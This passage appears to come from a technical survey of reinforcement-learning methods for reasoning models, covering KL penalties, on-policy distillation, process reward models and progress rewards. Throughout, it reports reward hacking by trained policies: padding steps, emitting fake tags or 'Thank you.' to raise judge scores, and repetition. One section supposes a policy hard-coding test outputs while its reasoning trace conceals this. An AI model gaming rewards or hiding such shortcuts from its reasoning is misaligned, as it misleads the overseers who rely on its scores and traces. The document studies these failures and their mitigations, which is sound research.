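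*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of resets in the ideal case. If every period reaches its optimum, each period multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after k periods the policy is the same as after a single run against the original reference with coefficient β/k. With β = 0.5 and a reference that is right 5% of the time, the success rate rises to 28% after the first period, 74% after the second and 96% after the third. By this formula, R1-Zero's 26 periods are equivalent to a single run with a coefficient of about 0.00004.

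In this ideal case, resets weaken the penalty, but the policy still keeps the original preferences among correct traces. Real periods also introduce accidental changes, and each reset copies them into the new reference, so drift accumulates. Suppose a stray word fills one position in 10,000 and doubles in frequency every period. The penalty measures only the latest doubling, so it is at most 0.69 nats per occurrence. After ten periods the word fills about one position in ten, and the penalty now discourages removing it.

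Developers reset the reference because a fixed one can eventually stall training. As the policy improves, the KL term grows and can dominate the reward. ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia recipe for long training runs, kept the penalty and reset the reference when the reward stopped rising.

Resets may also help when the reward comes from a learned model. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a stronger reward model standing in for the true preferences. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter model beat the human-written ones 62.2% of the time after GRPO with a fixed reference and 78.1% with resets. Three of the four models improved, and the fourth did about as well either way. Lowering β did not match the resets, although the formula suggests it should. The team attributes the benefit to long periods of training between resets, which lead the policy to regions where small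 changes to it barely affect its reward and where the reward model is more accurate. The experiments measured the quality of summaries and did not test whether a reasoning trace stays readable.

### Whether to keep the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two open training recipes from 2025, omit it, and Mistral left it out when training its reasoning model Magistral. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as further examples. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a teaching resource on training with human feedback, developers usually dropped the penalty to help the model learn more.

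The penalty also seemed to have lost its purpose. Developers first used it when training on human preferences, where a learned reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data, but an answer check stays as accurate when the policy's writing changes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* makes this argument for rewards based on correctness and length, which a program can measure directly. The blog post *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* also says that people feel safer removing the penalty when they can verify the reward.

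Ackermann and colleagues tested this with two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K word problems. A fixed rule checked the answers in some runs, while in others a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged them after being given the correct answer. The team also tried its own alternative to the penalty, gradient regularisation, which steers training away from places where a small change in the policy sharply changes the reward.

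| Reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a fixed rule supplied the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's test accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When a judge supplied it, the penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. Without any restraint, the policies learned to raise their scores from the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, while their accuracy fell. The penalty's coefficient of 0.05 came from other experiments and was not tuned, so a smaller value might have reduced accuracy less. Still, the results support the usual reasoning that the penalty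 is most useful when the policy can exploit the reward. A good alternative may do better than either keeping the penalty or dropping it.

The other argument for a penalty is that it keeps training stable. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of the Kimi models kept it for this reason. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a case where the penalty seems to have been necessary. Liao, Xie and colleagues trained small vision-language models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs a room contains or how far apart two objects are. Without the penalty (β = 0), training easily collapsed and the reward for following the answer format fell too, but training stayed stable with β = 0.0001.

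A penalty that small hardly affects the balance between reward and divergence, so it probably helped by steadying the updates. Liao and colleagues show the collapse for one pair of settings and suggest that it may be specific to their kind of problem. The penalty did not keep the reasoning intact. When prompted to write down its observations before answering, the model left that part empty in some responses. After the team added a reward for length, some responses contained extra empty tags.

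RLHF Book describes how such restraints have partly returned as models learn to use tools over long tasks. The newer methods limit how far the policy moves from the version that generated the training samples. This keeps the updates reliable, but that version changes throughout training, so staying close to it doesn't preserve any particular style.

The dispute over the penalty is only about accuracy and stability. A training recipe that drops the penalty and scores just as well may have made the model's reasoning harder to read without anyone noticing, because its benchmarks score only the answers.

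### The evidence on readability

*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* is one of the few experiments that vary the KL penalty and examine the reasoning traces. It was a project in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. The researchers trained two small models that had already learned from text written by R1, using KL coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

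Under negative coefficients, the models often kept their correct, readable reasoning, then added hundreds of random or repeated characters. This was the easiest way to diverge, since it left the useful part of the trace unchanged. At a low sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, the traces often stayed readable even with a coefficient of −0.05. High temperatures affected the language more than the penalty did. At a temperature of 1.5, with an added reward for variety, nonsense words appeared throughout traces that still reached the right answer.

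But rewarding a model for diverging is different from removing a penalty for it. For the positive coefficients that developers use, the project's charts show accuracy and how often a trace contained the word "determine" (a test of whether the model could avoid a word on request), but not how readable the traces were at each coefficient.

The finished R1 models are indirect evidence that a KL penalty may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with one, yet R1-Zero mixed languages and R1 needed a separate reward for language consistency. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Claude models were easier to read, but Anthropic hasn't published enough about their training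 to show whether a KL penalty was the reason.

Even R1's poor legibility is uncertain. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the study's test of R1 with a different hosting company and got an average illegibility score of 2.30, compared with 4.30 in the original. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% of the original traces scored above 7. Some of the gibberish may therefore have come from how the first host ran the model.

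*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) measures legibility separately from correctness in traces from 12 models. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of a KL penalty, because they differ in too many other ways. A direct test would train the same model at several penalty coefficients, with a fixed reference, and use measures like these to score the traces that reach correct answers. Until someone runs that test, the claim that a KL penalty keeps reasoning readable rests mostly on the mathematics of the optimum and on indirect evidence.

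### Why likely text can still be poor reasoning

Token probabilities track the meaning of a trace only loosely. Suppose a calculation needs the word "two" and the reference mistakenly writes "three" 20% of the time. A policy that always writes "three" there incurs a penalty of log 5, or 1.6 nats, for a false step. A policy that replaces a common word with an equally clear synonym that the reference uses 1% of the time incurs a penalty of log 100, or 4.6 nats, which is almost three times as large for a harmless change.

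The penalty is also small when the policy leaves something out. If the reference checks its work in half of its traces, a policy that never checks but otherwise writes the same way has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, which gives a penalty of 0.0007 at β = 0.001. The penalty mainly discourages text that the reference rarely writes, and this reference skips the check half the time.

The penalty can even make a trace less honest. Suppose a policy can pass a coding task's tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. A reference that normally solves problems properly would rarely state such a plan, so stating it increases the penalty. If the policy can hard-code the outputs without stating the plan first, it scores better with a trace that reads like ordinary problem solving and never mentions the hard-coding.

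How much a penalty helps also depends on the reference. R1-Zero's first reference was a base model that hadn't been trained to write long, readable solutions, and its later references were versions of R1-Zero itself.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation uses a stronger model, the teacher, as the reference, and can use closeness to the teacher as the only reward. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token.

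DeepSeek's small models learned from text that R1 had written. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, explains that a student trained this way only practises in situations the teacher gets into. When it later makes a mistake the teacher would never make, it has had no practice continuing from there, and its errors compound. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own mistakes instead.

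The loss is the divergence from the teacher π_T, measured on the student's samples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

The lab sets each token's advantage to log π_T − log π, where π_T is the token's probability under the teacher and π is its probability under the student. A token with probability 40% under the student and 2% under the teacher gets −3.0, and one that is twice as likely under the teacher as under the student gets +0.69. Each advantage excludes the token's effect on later tokens. In code that already has a KL penalty, a developer can switch to this method by changing one line to replace the reference model with the teacher.

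This signal can miss a wrong final answer, as one of the lab's examples shows. A question asks how many whole ice cubes are left in a frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, treats the question as plain arithmetic. The much larger teacher penalises the tokens that begin the misleading phrases, which is far more specific than a single mark for the whole response. But it doesn't penalise the wrong final answer, because given everything the student has already written, the teacher also predicts that answer.

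### Results and costs

The lab took inspiration from results that Alibaba's Qwen team reported for an 8-billion-parameter model. The first row below shows results for a model fine-tuned on teacher-written text, and the other two show results after further training.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
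| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In a similar experiment, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with solutions from another reasoning model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The lab estimates that further fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, distillation needed 9 times less computation than fine-tuning if the fine-tuning text already existed, and about 30 times less if the teacher had to write it first. Both ratios depend on extending a trend line, since the lab did not train on 2 million prompts.

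The lab's figure of a 50- to 100-fold saving comes from a different test. The lab first trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for the original training. This test measures how much computation it takes to copy a skill that reinforcement learning has already found. The lab says reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for good strategies, and distillation doesn't have to repeat that search.

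In another experiment, closer to keeping a model near a readable reference, the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then distilled the original Qwen3-8B into the fine-tuned model on general chat prompts. Instruction following recovered to 83%, and document knowledge rose to 41%. A developer might restore readable reasoning after outcome training in the same way, with the readable earlier model as teacher, though the lab did not try this.

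### Where distillation fails

The lab calls this reward "unhackable" because a student can only score well by writing text to which the teacher assigns high probability. A high score therefore shows agreement with the teacher, and the teacher can be wrong, as the ice cube answer shows. The teacher also has to judge text it would never have written. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, a 2026 paper that the blog post *On Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises, found token-by-token scoring surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

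A higher-scoring teacher doesn't guarantee a better student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, finds that for distillation to succeed, the teacher and student must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training. When distillation was failing, the researchers recovered it by first fine-tuning the student on text from the teacher, or by choosing prompts that suited the teacher.

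Style can also account for much of the signal. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that, in a variant where a model teaches itself, some of the tokens with the largest divergence may differ only in style. These differences are noise for a developer who wants accuracy, but they could be useful to one who wants the student to write like a readable teacher.

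### Adding an outcome reward

Thinking Machines Lab left the combination with outcome rewards to future work. The simplest version adds the two signals at each token:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\hat{A}_i+\lambda\big[\log\pi_T(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})-\log\pi(y_{i,t}\mid y_{i,<t})\big]$$

Apart from GRPO's rescaling of rewards, this is the KL-penalised objective with the teacher as the reference and λ as β, so it has the same optimum. If the teacher solves a problem 70% of the time and λ is 1, the best student solves it 86% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it almost always succeeds. An answer check can therefore make the student more accurate than its teacher, and the wrong ice cube answer would now count against the response. Among correct solutions, the best student keeps the teacher's relative probabilities. Choosing λ raises the earlier problem again, because a small value lets the traces drift and a large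 one preserves the teacher's mistakes.

Developers can also keep the two signals in separate stages. By 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo and Zhipu's GLM-5, like Qwen3, used on-policy distillation after pre-training. VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure company, describes a version with several teachers, each specialising in one field where it can learn from outcome rewards. A single student then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation. VESSL AI argues that training on all the fields in one reinforcement learning run makes them interfere, while training on them in sequence makes the model forget the earlier ones. This is a vendor's summary, not a controlled comparison, but the forgetting resembles what happened to Qwen3-8B when it was trained on the company documents.

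In the staged version, the outcome reward affects the student only through its teachers. The student imitates their writing as closely as their problem solving, so if a specialist teacher's traces became hard to read during outcome training, the student's traces will be hard to read too.

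## Adding up step scores, and the bounded forms that replaced the sum

A KL penalty and on-policy distillation reward text that is likely under another model, while a PRM is meant to judge the reasoning itself. The most direct way to use one alongside an answer check is to add its scores for all the steps to the answer reward:

$$R(y)=c\cdot\mathrm{correct}(y)+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k$$

Here p_k is the PRM's score for step k, usually between 0 and 1, and K is the number of steps. The term correct(y) is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 otherwise, and c and α are weights.

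The sum rewards padding because it grows with the number of steps. Three good steps at 0.95 total 2.85, while ten padded steps at 0.9 total 9.0. If α is 1 and the reward c for a correct answer is 5, the short solution scores 7.85 when its answer is right, and the padded one scores 9.0 even when its answer is wrong. Raising c helps only up to a point, because the policy can keep writing padded steps, each adding 0.9, until it reaches the length limit.

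### The summed reward in training

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this reward with the same weights, 5 and 1. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model by current standards, with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and tested it on MATH, a collection of contest problems. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward still to come, and credits each step with the rewards from that point onwards.

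The team's PRM was trained on automatic labels. For each step, a larger model generated eight continuations, and the step was labeled correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. An empty step such as "Step done." rarely prevents a continuation from reaching the right answer, so this method would usually label it correct.

The policy soon exploited this. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" without doing any of these things, and the PRM scored the three steps 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji. Some scored as low as 0.12, but every positive score still raised the total, which reached 146.42.

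| Reward | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Answer check only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.57% | 27.12% |
| Answer check and summed PRM scores | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Answer check and PRM with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Answer check and PRM with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Answer check and PRM with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

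The fourth row shows the model after one pass over the data, because its accuracy fell further with more passes. The ORM made no difference, and Gao and colleagues suggest that it added nothing once an answer check was available. Normalising the PRM's scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the fall in accuracy. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes and 12.36% after five.

Padding can still raise a score that has been corrected for length, whether by dividing the sum by the number of steps or by subtracting a fixed amount per step. Gao and colleagues built artificial solutions that repeated their last sentence, and with enough repetitions these scored above the original under both corrections. Padding can raise an average without fixing a weak step. Steps scored 0.95, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.82, and adding ten empty steps scored 0.9 raises the average to 0.88. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports similar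 padding in training, where the average step score made up 40% of the reward. The policy learned to raise the share of steps marked correct by splitting simple operations into needless sub-steps.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs, which a developer can use separately or together. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k=\min(p_k-\eta,\,0)$$

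With η = 0.8, steps at 0.95 and 0.9 both earn 0, a step at 0.3 earns −0.5, and an emoji that scores 0.12 earns −0.68. The three good steps and the ten padded ones now tie at zero, so their ranking depends on the answer check. Clip therefore penalizes weak steps but never rewards good ones. This creates a milder incentive than the one to pad: a policy can avoid the risk of a penalty by leaving out a difficult step.

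Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing from the PRM because the answer check already covers it:

$$r_k=\begin{cases}p_k-p_{k+1}&k<K-1\\ p_k&k=K-1\\ 0&k=K\end{cases}$$

In a four-step solution whose first three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the first step's score. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.6, that step's score. PPO would therefore credit each step except the last with its own score plus the answer reward, however many steps follow. Ten padded steps that each score 0.9 receive a total of 0.9 instead of 9.0.

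Both repairs stopped the collapse but added little to the gains from the answer check alone. Gao and colleagues compared the combined version with answer-only training on six models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. On MATH, the combined version raised accuracy by an average of about 0.4 points when the model always chose the most likely token, though it lowered one model's accuracy by 0.4 points. With sampled tokens, all six models improved, by an average of 1.2 points. Most of the paper's larger headline gains are relative to the untrained models and come from the answer reward.

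### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the padding problem long before language models. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The designers rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but forgot to penalise it for moving away. The agent rode in circles near the start, collecting the reward on every lap.

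Designers call an extra reward of this kind a shaping reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add one without changing which behaviour is best. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Training on reasoning often sets γ to 1. The bicycle would then lose on the way out exactly what it gained on the way in, and a full lap would earn nothing.

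For a language model, the state is the question plus the steps written so far. Suppose a solution has three steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, with γ = 1. Its shaping rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+[\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]=\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each middle potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last potentials remain. Suppose the potential is 0.2 for the question alone, 0.5 after the first step, 0.8 after the second and 0 for any finished solution. The steps earn +0.3, +0.3 and −0.8, for a total of −0.2. A ten-step solution that reaches 0.9 on its first step, stays there through eight padded steps and then finishes earns +0.7, eight zeros and −0.9, which also totals −0.2. Every solution to the question receives the same total from its steps, so only the answer reward determines which is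 best.

Ng and his co-authors also proved that any other form of shaping reward can make a worse policy look best in some problems, unless the designer knows more about the problem. A bonus for each step can favour longer solutions, and *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which solution the reward favours.

### What the guarantee assumes

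The argument holds only if the potential of a finished solution is zero, or at least the same for every solution. Grześ (2017) gives a small counterexample in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* where this condition fails. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000 and 110, so shaping favors the ending whose original reward is 0.

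This condition is easy to break when the potential is a score for text. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, use a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its GRPO group. They present their method as potential-based and cite the guarantee, but they leave the finished response with its full score. The sum then telescopes to that response's diversity, which is an ordinary bonus and can change which response scores best. Their potential also depends on the rest of the group, not only on the state. In practice, their main safeguard is giving the bonus only to correct answers. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) does the same with a model that scores the quality of thinking, and its shaping total equals the score of the final response.

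Another assumption is that the discount is fixed. *SHAPE* (2026), a training method built on potential-based shaping, uses a discount that depends on length. In general, if the discount in the shaping reward differs from the one in training, the middle terms no longer cancel exactly.

Delta looks like potential-based shaping with the signs reversed, but it gives each difference one step earlier. Under the 1999 formula, with a final potential of zero, the shaping rewards from step k onwards add up to −Φ(s_{k−1}), which is fixed before the policy writes step k. Under Delta, the rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k, which depends on step k, so Delta still pushes each step towards a higher PRM score. This lets it influence the reasoning, but also means that the guarantee doesn't cover Delta.

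Even when every assumption holds, the result applies to the best policy, and real training runs stop well before reaching it. Shaping can still help during training. If the potential estimates the chance of success, a step that lowers this chance from 0.8 to 0.2 receives −0.6 immediately, before the final answer is graded. Progress rewards, covered in the next section, use a similar difference. But shaping only helps this way if each step is credited separately. Standard GRPO doesn't do that, and subtracting the group's mean cancels a constant of −0.2 in every total.

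Perfect invariance protects the answer from the PRM, but it also prevents the PRM from favoring one correct solution over another, which many developers want a process signal to do. In the mask problem, potential-based shaping adds the same total to the flawless solution and to the one with "2 days in a day", so the best policy can still write either.

### Extending the guarantee to language models

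Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two newer forms of optimality-preserving shaping to training with an answer check. Their short paper appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Both methods accept any step scores and don't require the designer to construct a potential function.

The first, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's average step score from each of its steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, so they become +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4. The adjusted scores always add up to zero, and if a solution is padded to ten steps that all score 0.9, each step's adjusted score is zero.

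The second is Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), which also uses the result of the answer check. If the answer is right, ADOPS raises the solution's PRM total to the highest PRM total available, unless it is already there. If the answer is wrong, ADOPS lowers the total only as far as needed to keep the solution behind the correct ones. In the opening example, the padded wrong solution keeps its 9.0. The short correct one rises from 2.85 to 9.0 and gets 1 more for its correct answer.

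Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 prompts in many subjects. Each step is labeled +1 for good or −1 for poor. For each prompt, they checked which solutions reached the highest combined reward.

| Shaping | Correct, highest reward | Correct, lower reward | Wrong, highest reward | Wrong, lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed labels | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
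| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| GRM | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Under the summed labels, most correct solutions did not receive the highest reward. Many of them may have scored below longer correct solutions, which would be an unwanted preference for length but would not by itself lead to wrong answers. The more serious failure is that 3.2% of solutions were wrong and still received the highest reward. Delta has more such solutions, although some probably belong to prompts with no correct solution in the dataset.

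GRM's clean results follow from the algebra, since its adjusted scores cancel within every solution. The analysis ranks existing solutions without training a model, so it can't show whether either method helps a model learn. GRM's guarantee also covers only the total for a whole solution. A method that credits a step only with later rewards, as PPO does, would still push the policy to raise its later scores, because doing so raises the average that GRM subtracts from the earlier steps.

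### Valuing a solution by its weakest step

Developers who use a PRM to pick the best of many finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score. This makes sense for mathematics, where one false step can ruin an argument. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought the same rule into training with a method called PURE. If w is the position of the lowest score, the return credited to step t is

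$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(p_t,\dots,p_n)&t\le w\\0&t>w\end{cases}$$

Ten padded steps at 0.9 now score 0.9 in total, and three good steps at 0.95 score 0.95, so the padded solution scores lower. The steps before the weakest one share its score, and the PRM neither rewards nor penalizes the steps after it.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues left the sum in place and changed the scores that go into it:

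$$p_k^{*}=\frac{\exp(-p_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-p_j/T)}\,p_k$$

The fraction gives more weight to lower scores, and when T is small, almost all the weight goes to the lowest. For example, suppose the steps of a solution score 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8 (the PRM can give negative scores). At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the middle step gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the transformed scores add up to almost exactly −0.5.

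One of the paper's training examples is a nine-step solution in which the first three steps only plan, and the other six attempt the problem and contain mistakes. Summing gives the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gives the other six steps negative advantages. A policy trained this way learns to plan without ever solving the problem. In the weakest-step form, with T set to 1 for illustration, all nine advantages are negative, and the first wrong step gets the largest penalty, −0.32.

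### PRM-only, answer-only and mixed training

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements of individual steps, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 8,000 MATH problems. They compared three versions. One used only the PRM, one used only the answer check, and the mixed version used the PRM on every problem and the answer check on a random tenth of them, about 800. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

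| Base model | Before training | PRM only | Answer check only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

With the weakest-step form, training with a PRM alone roughly matched training with an answer check on every problem, and the versions with a PRM reached the same MATH accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. The summed form failed much as it had for Gao and colleagues. On the Qwen2.5-Math models, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, well below that of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model.

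The mixed version's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less secure than it looks in the table, because it comes almost entirely from AMC23, a small contest benchmark on which the mixed version scored 82.5% and the other two 60.0%. Without AMC23, its lead over both shrinks to about 0.6 points. On the other two base models, the mixed version still leads by about 2.5 points or more without AMC23, so combining the signals probably did help. All these scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, so a version that peaks and then declines looks better than it would at the end of training.

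The tenth also refers only to checked answers. The PRM had already learned from a large set of human step labels, so the total supervision was more than 800 answers. The result suggests that a developer with a good PRM can use problems with unchecked answers, as long as some checked ones remain in the mixture.

### The hacking that remained

The weakest-step form delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In PRM-only training on the Qwen2.5-Math models, the share of correct answers dropped sharply at step 270 while the PRM's reward kept rising. The policy had begun to write irrelevant responses such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. The PRM reads a solution from left to right and scores each step using only the text so far, so a harmless opening remark gets a high score even when it is the whole response. Taking the minimum doesn't correct this, because adding a step can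 never raise the minimum and a response with no mathematics has no false step to lower it.

The way the team first computed advantages caused a related failure. Their baseline, the value they subtracted to judge whether a response did better than others, penalised responses with more steps. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, so the PRM had no separate steps to grade. Subtracting the baseline per token fixed this.

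Answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept the standard mixture stable, but the balance between the signals mattered. When the team doubled the PRM's weight in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B, training went well until step 361, when long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers began to appear. The answer check passed them, the PRM had never learned to penalize repetition, and training collapsed within five updates. Withholding the reward from responses flagged by a repetition detector didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

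Repetition also occurs in other kinds of training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques of responses, with a process reward for resembling human critiques. Late in training, the model wrote the same critique again and again, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers instructed the model that measured the resemblance to check for repeated arguments first.

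The weakest-step rule may also discourage self-correction, a useful habit that R1-Zero learned. A trace that corrects a mistake has to contain a wrong step. If the PRM scores that step low, the whole solution scores no higher, even though a later step fixes the mistake.

Changing the PRM's weight during training is a different kind of protection. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit video over many turns, using GRPO with a process reward for each turn. With a fixed weight, the process reward rose and the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agents used up their allowed turns on behaviour the judge scored highly, and 44.1% of their attempts ended before delivering a result, compared with 0.3% under outcome-only training.

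The researchers then lowered the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On three of the four task types, the agents matched outcome-only training, with an average score of 0.568 compared with 0.559. On the fourth, Fine Cut, they improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

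## Step rewards derived from outcomes: progress verifiers and PRIME

The labels for Gao and colleagues' PRM came from sampled continuations, not human annotators. Several training schemes extend this idea by deriving the whole step reward from checks on final answers. Instead of hand labelling, they use extra computation to sample more text or to train a second model alongside the policy.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

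The usual way to score a partial solution, meaning a question and the first few steps, is to have a model write N continuations and count the M that reach the right answer. The score is M/N. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes two methods for labelling PRM training data that do this, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this score the soft estimate. Gao and colleagues used the hard estimate, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. The hard estimate is very generous, since with their eight continuations, a step that leaves each continuation only a 10% chance of success still gets a 1 more than half the time.

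Either score mixes the quality of the latest step with the quality of everything before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two partial solutions. The next step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 in one and raises it by 0.20 in the other. Ranking the steps by the resulting chance of success can still put the harmful step first, because it started from a better position.

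They therefore reward the change. A second model, the prover, finishes the solution from before and after each step. If q_k is the prover's chance of reaching the right answer after step k, the progress made by that step is

$$A^{\mu}_k=q_k-q_{k-1}$$

where μ stands for the prover. Suppose the prover succeeds 30% of the time from the first two steps and 60% of the time once the third is there. The third step earns 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3. If the fourth step only restates the third, the chance stays at 0.6 and the step earns nothing, so padding doesn't pay. If the fifth contains a slip that cuts the chance to 0.1, it earns −0.5. The third step keeps its +0.3 even if the solution ends in a wrong answer, whereas GRPO with an outcome reward would give all five steps the same negative advantage.

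Sampling continuations for every step during training would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues sampled them beforehand and trained a model, the process advantage verifier (PAV), to predict the result.

### Choosing the prover

A very strong prover can finish correctly from almost any partial solution, so its chance of success is almost the same whether the policy writes a good step or a useless one. The same is true of a very weak prover, because it fails from almost any partial solution.

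One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let the policy make K attempts and keep a correct one if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, this "best-of-K" prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table shows the same step under three such provers.

| Prover | Chance before the step | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.085 | 0.205 | 0.12 |
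| Best of 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Best of 32 | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.06 |

Setlur and colleagues saw this pattern when they used PAVs to guide a 2-billion-parameter model's search through possible solutions. Best-of-4 provers worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. In a toy task that required a policy to produce a hidden five-token sequence, the progress reward helped only with provers of intermediate strength. When the team rewarded the policy for a strong prover's chance of success, rather than for the change in that chance, the policy learned to do nothing but rephrase the question, since the prover could solve the problem from there.

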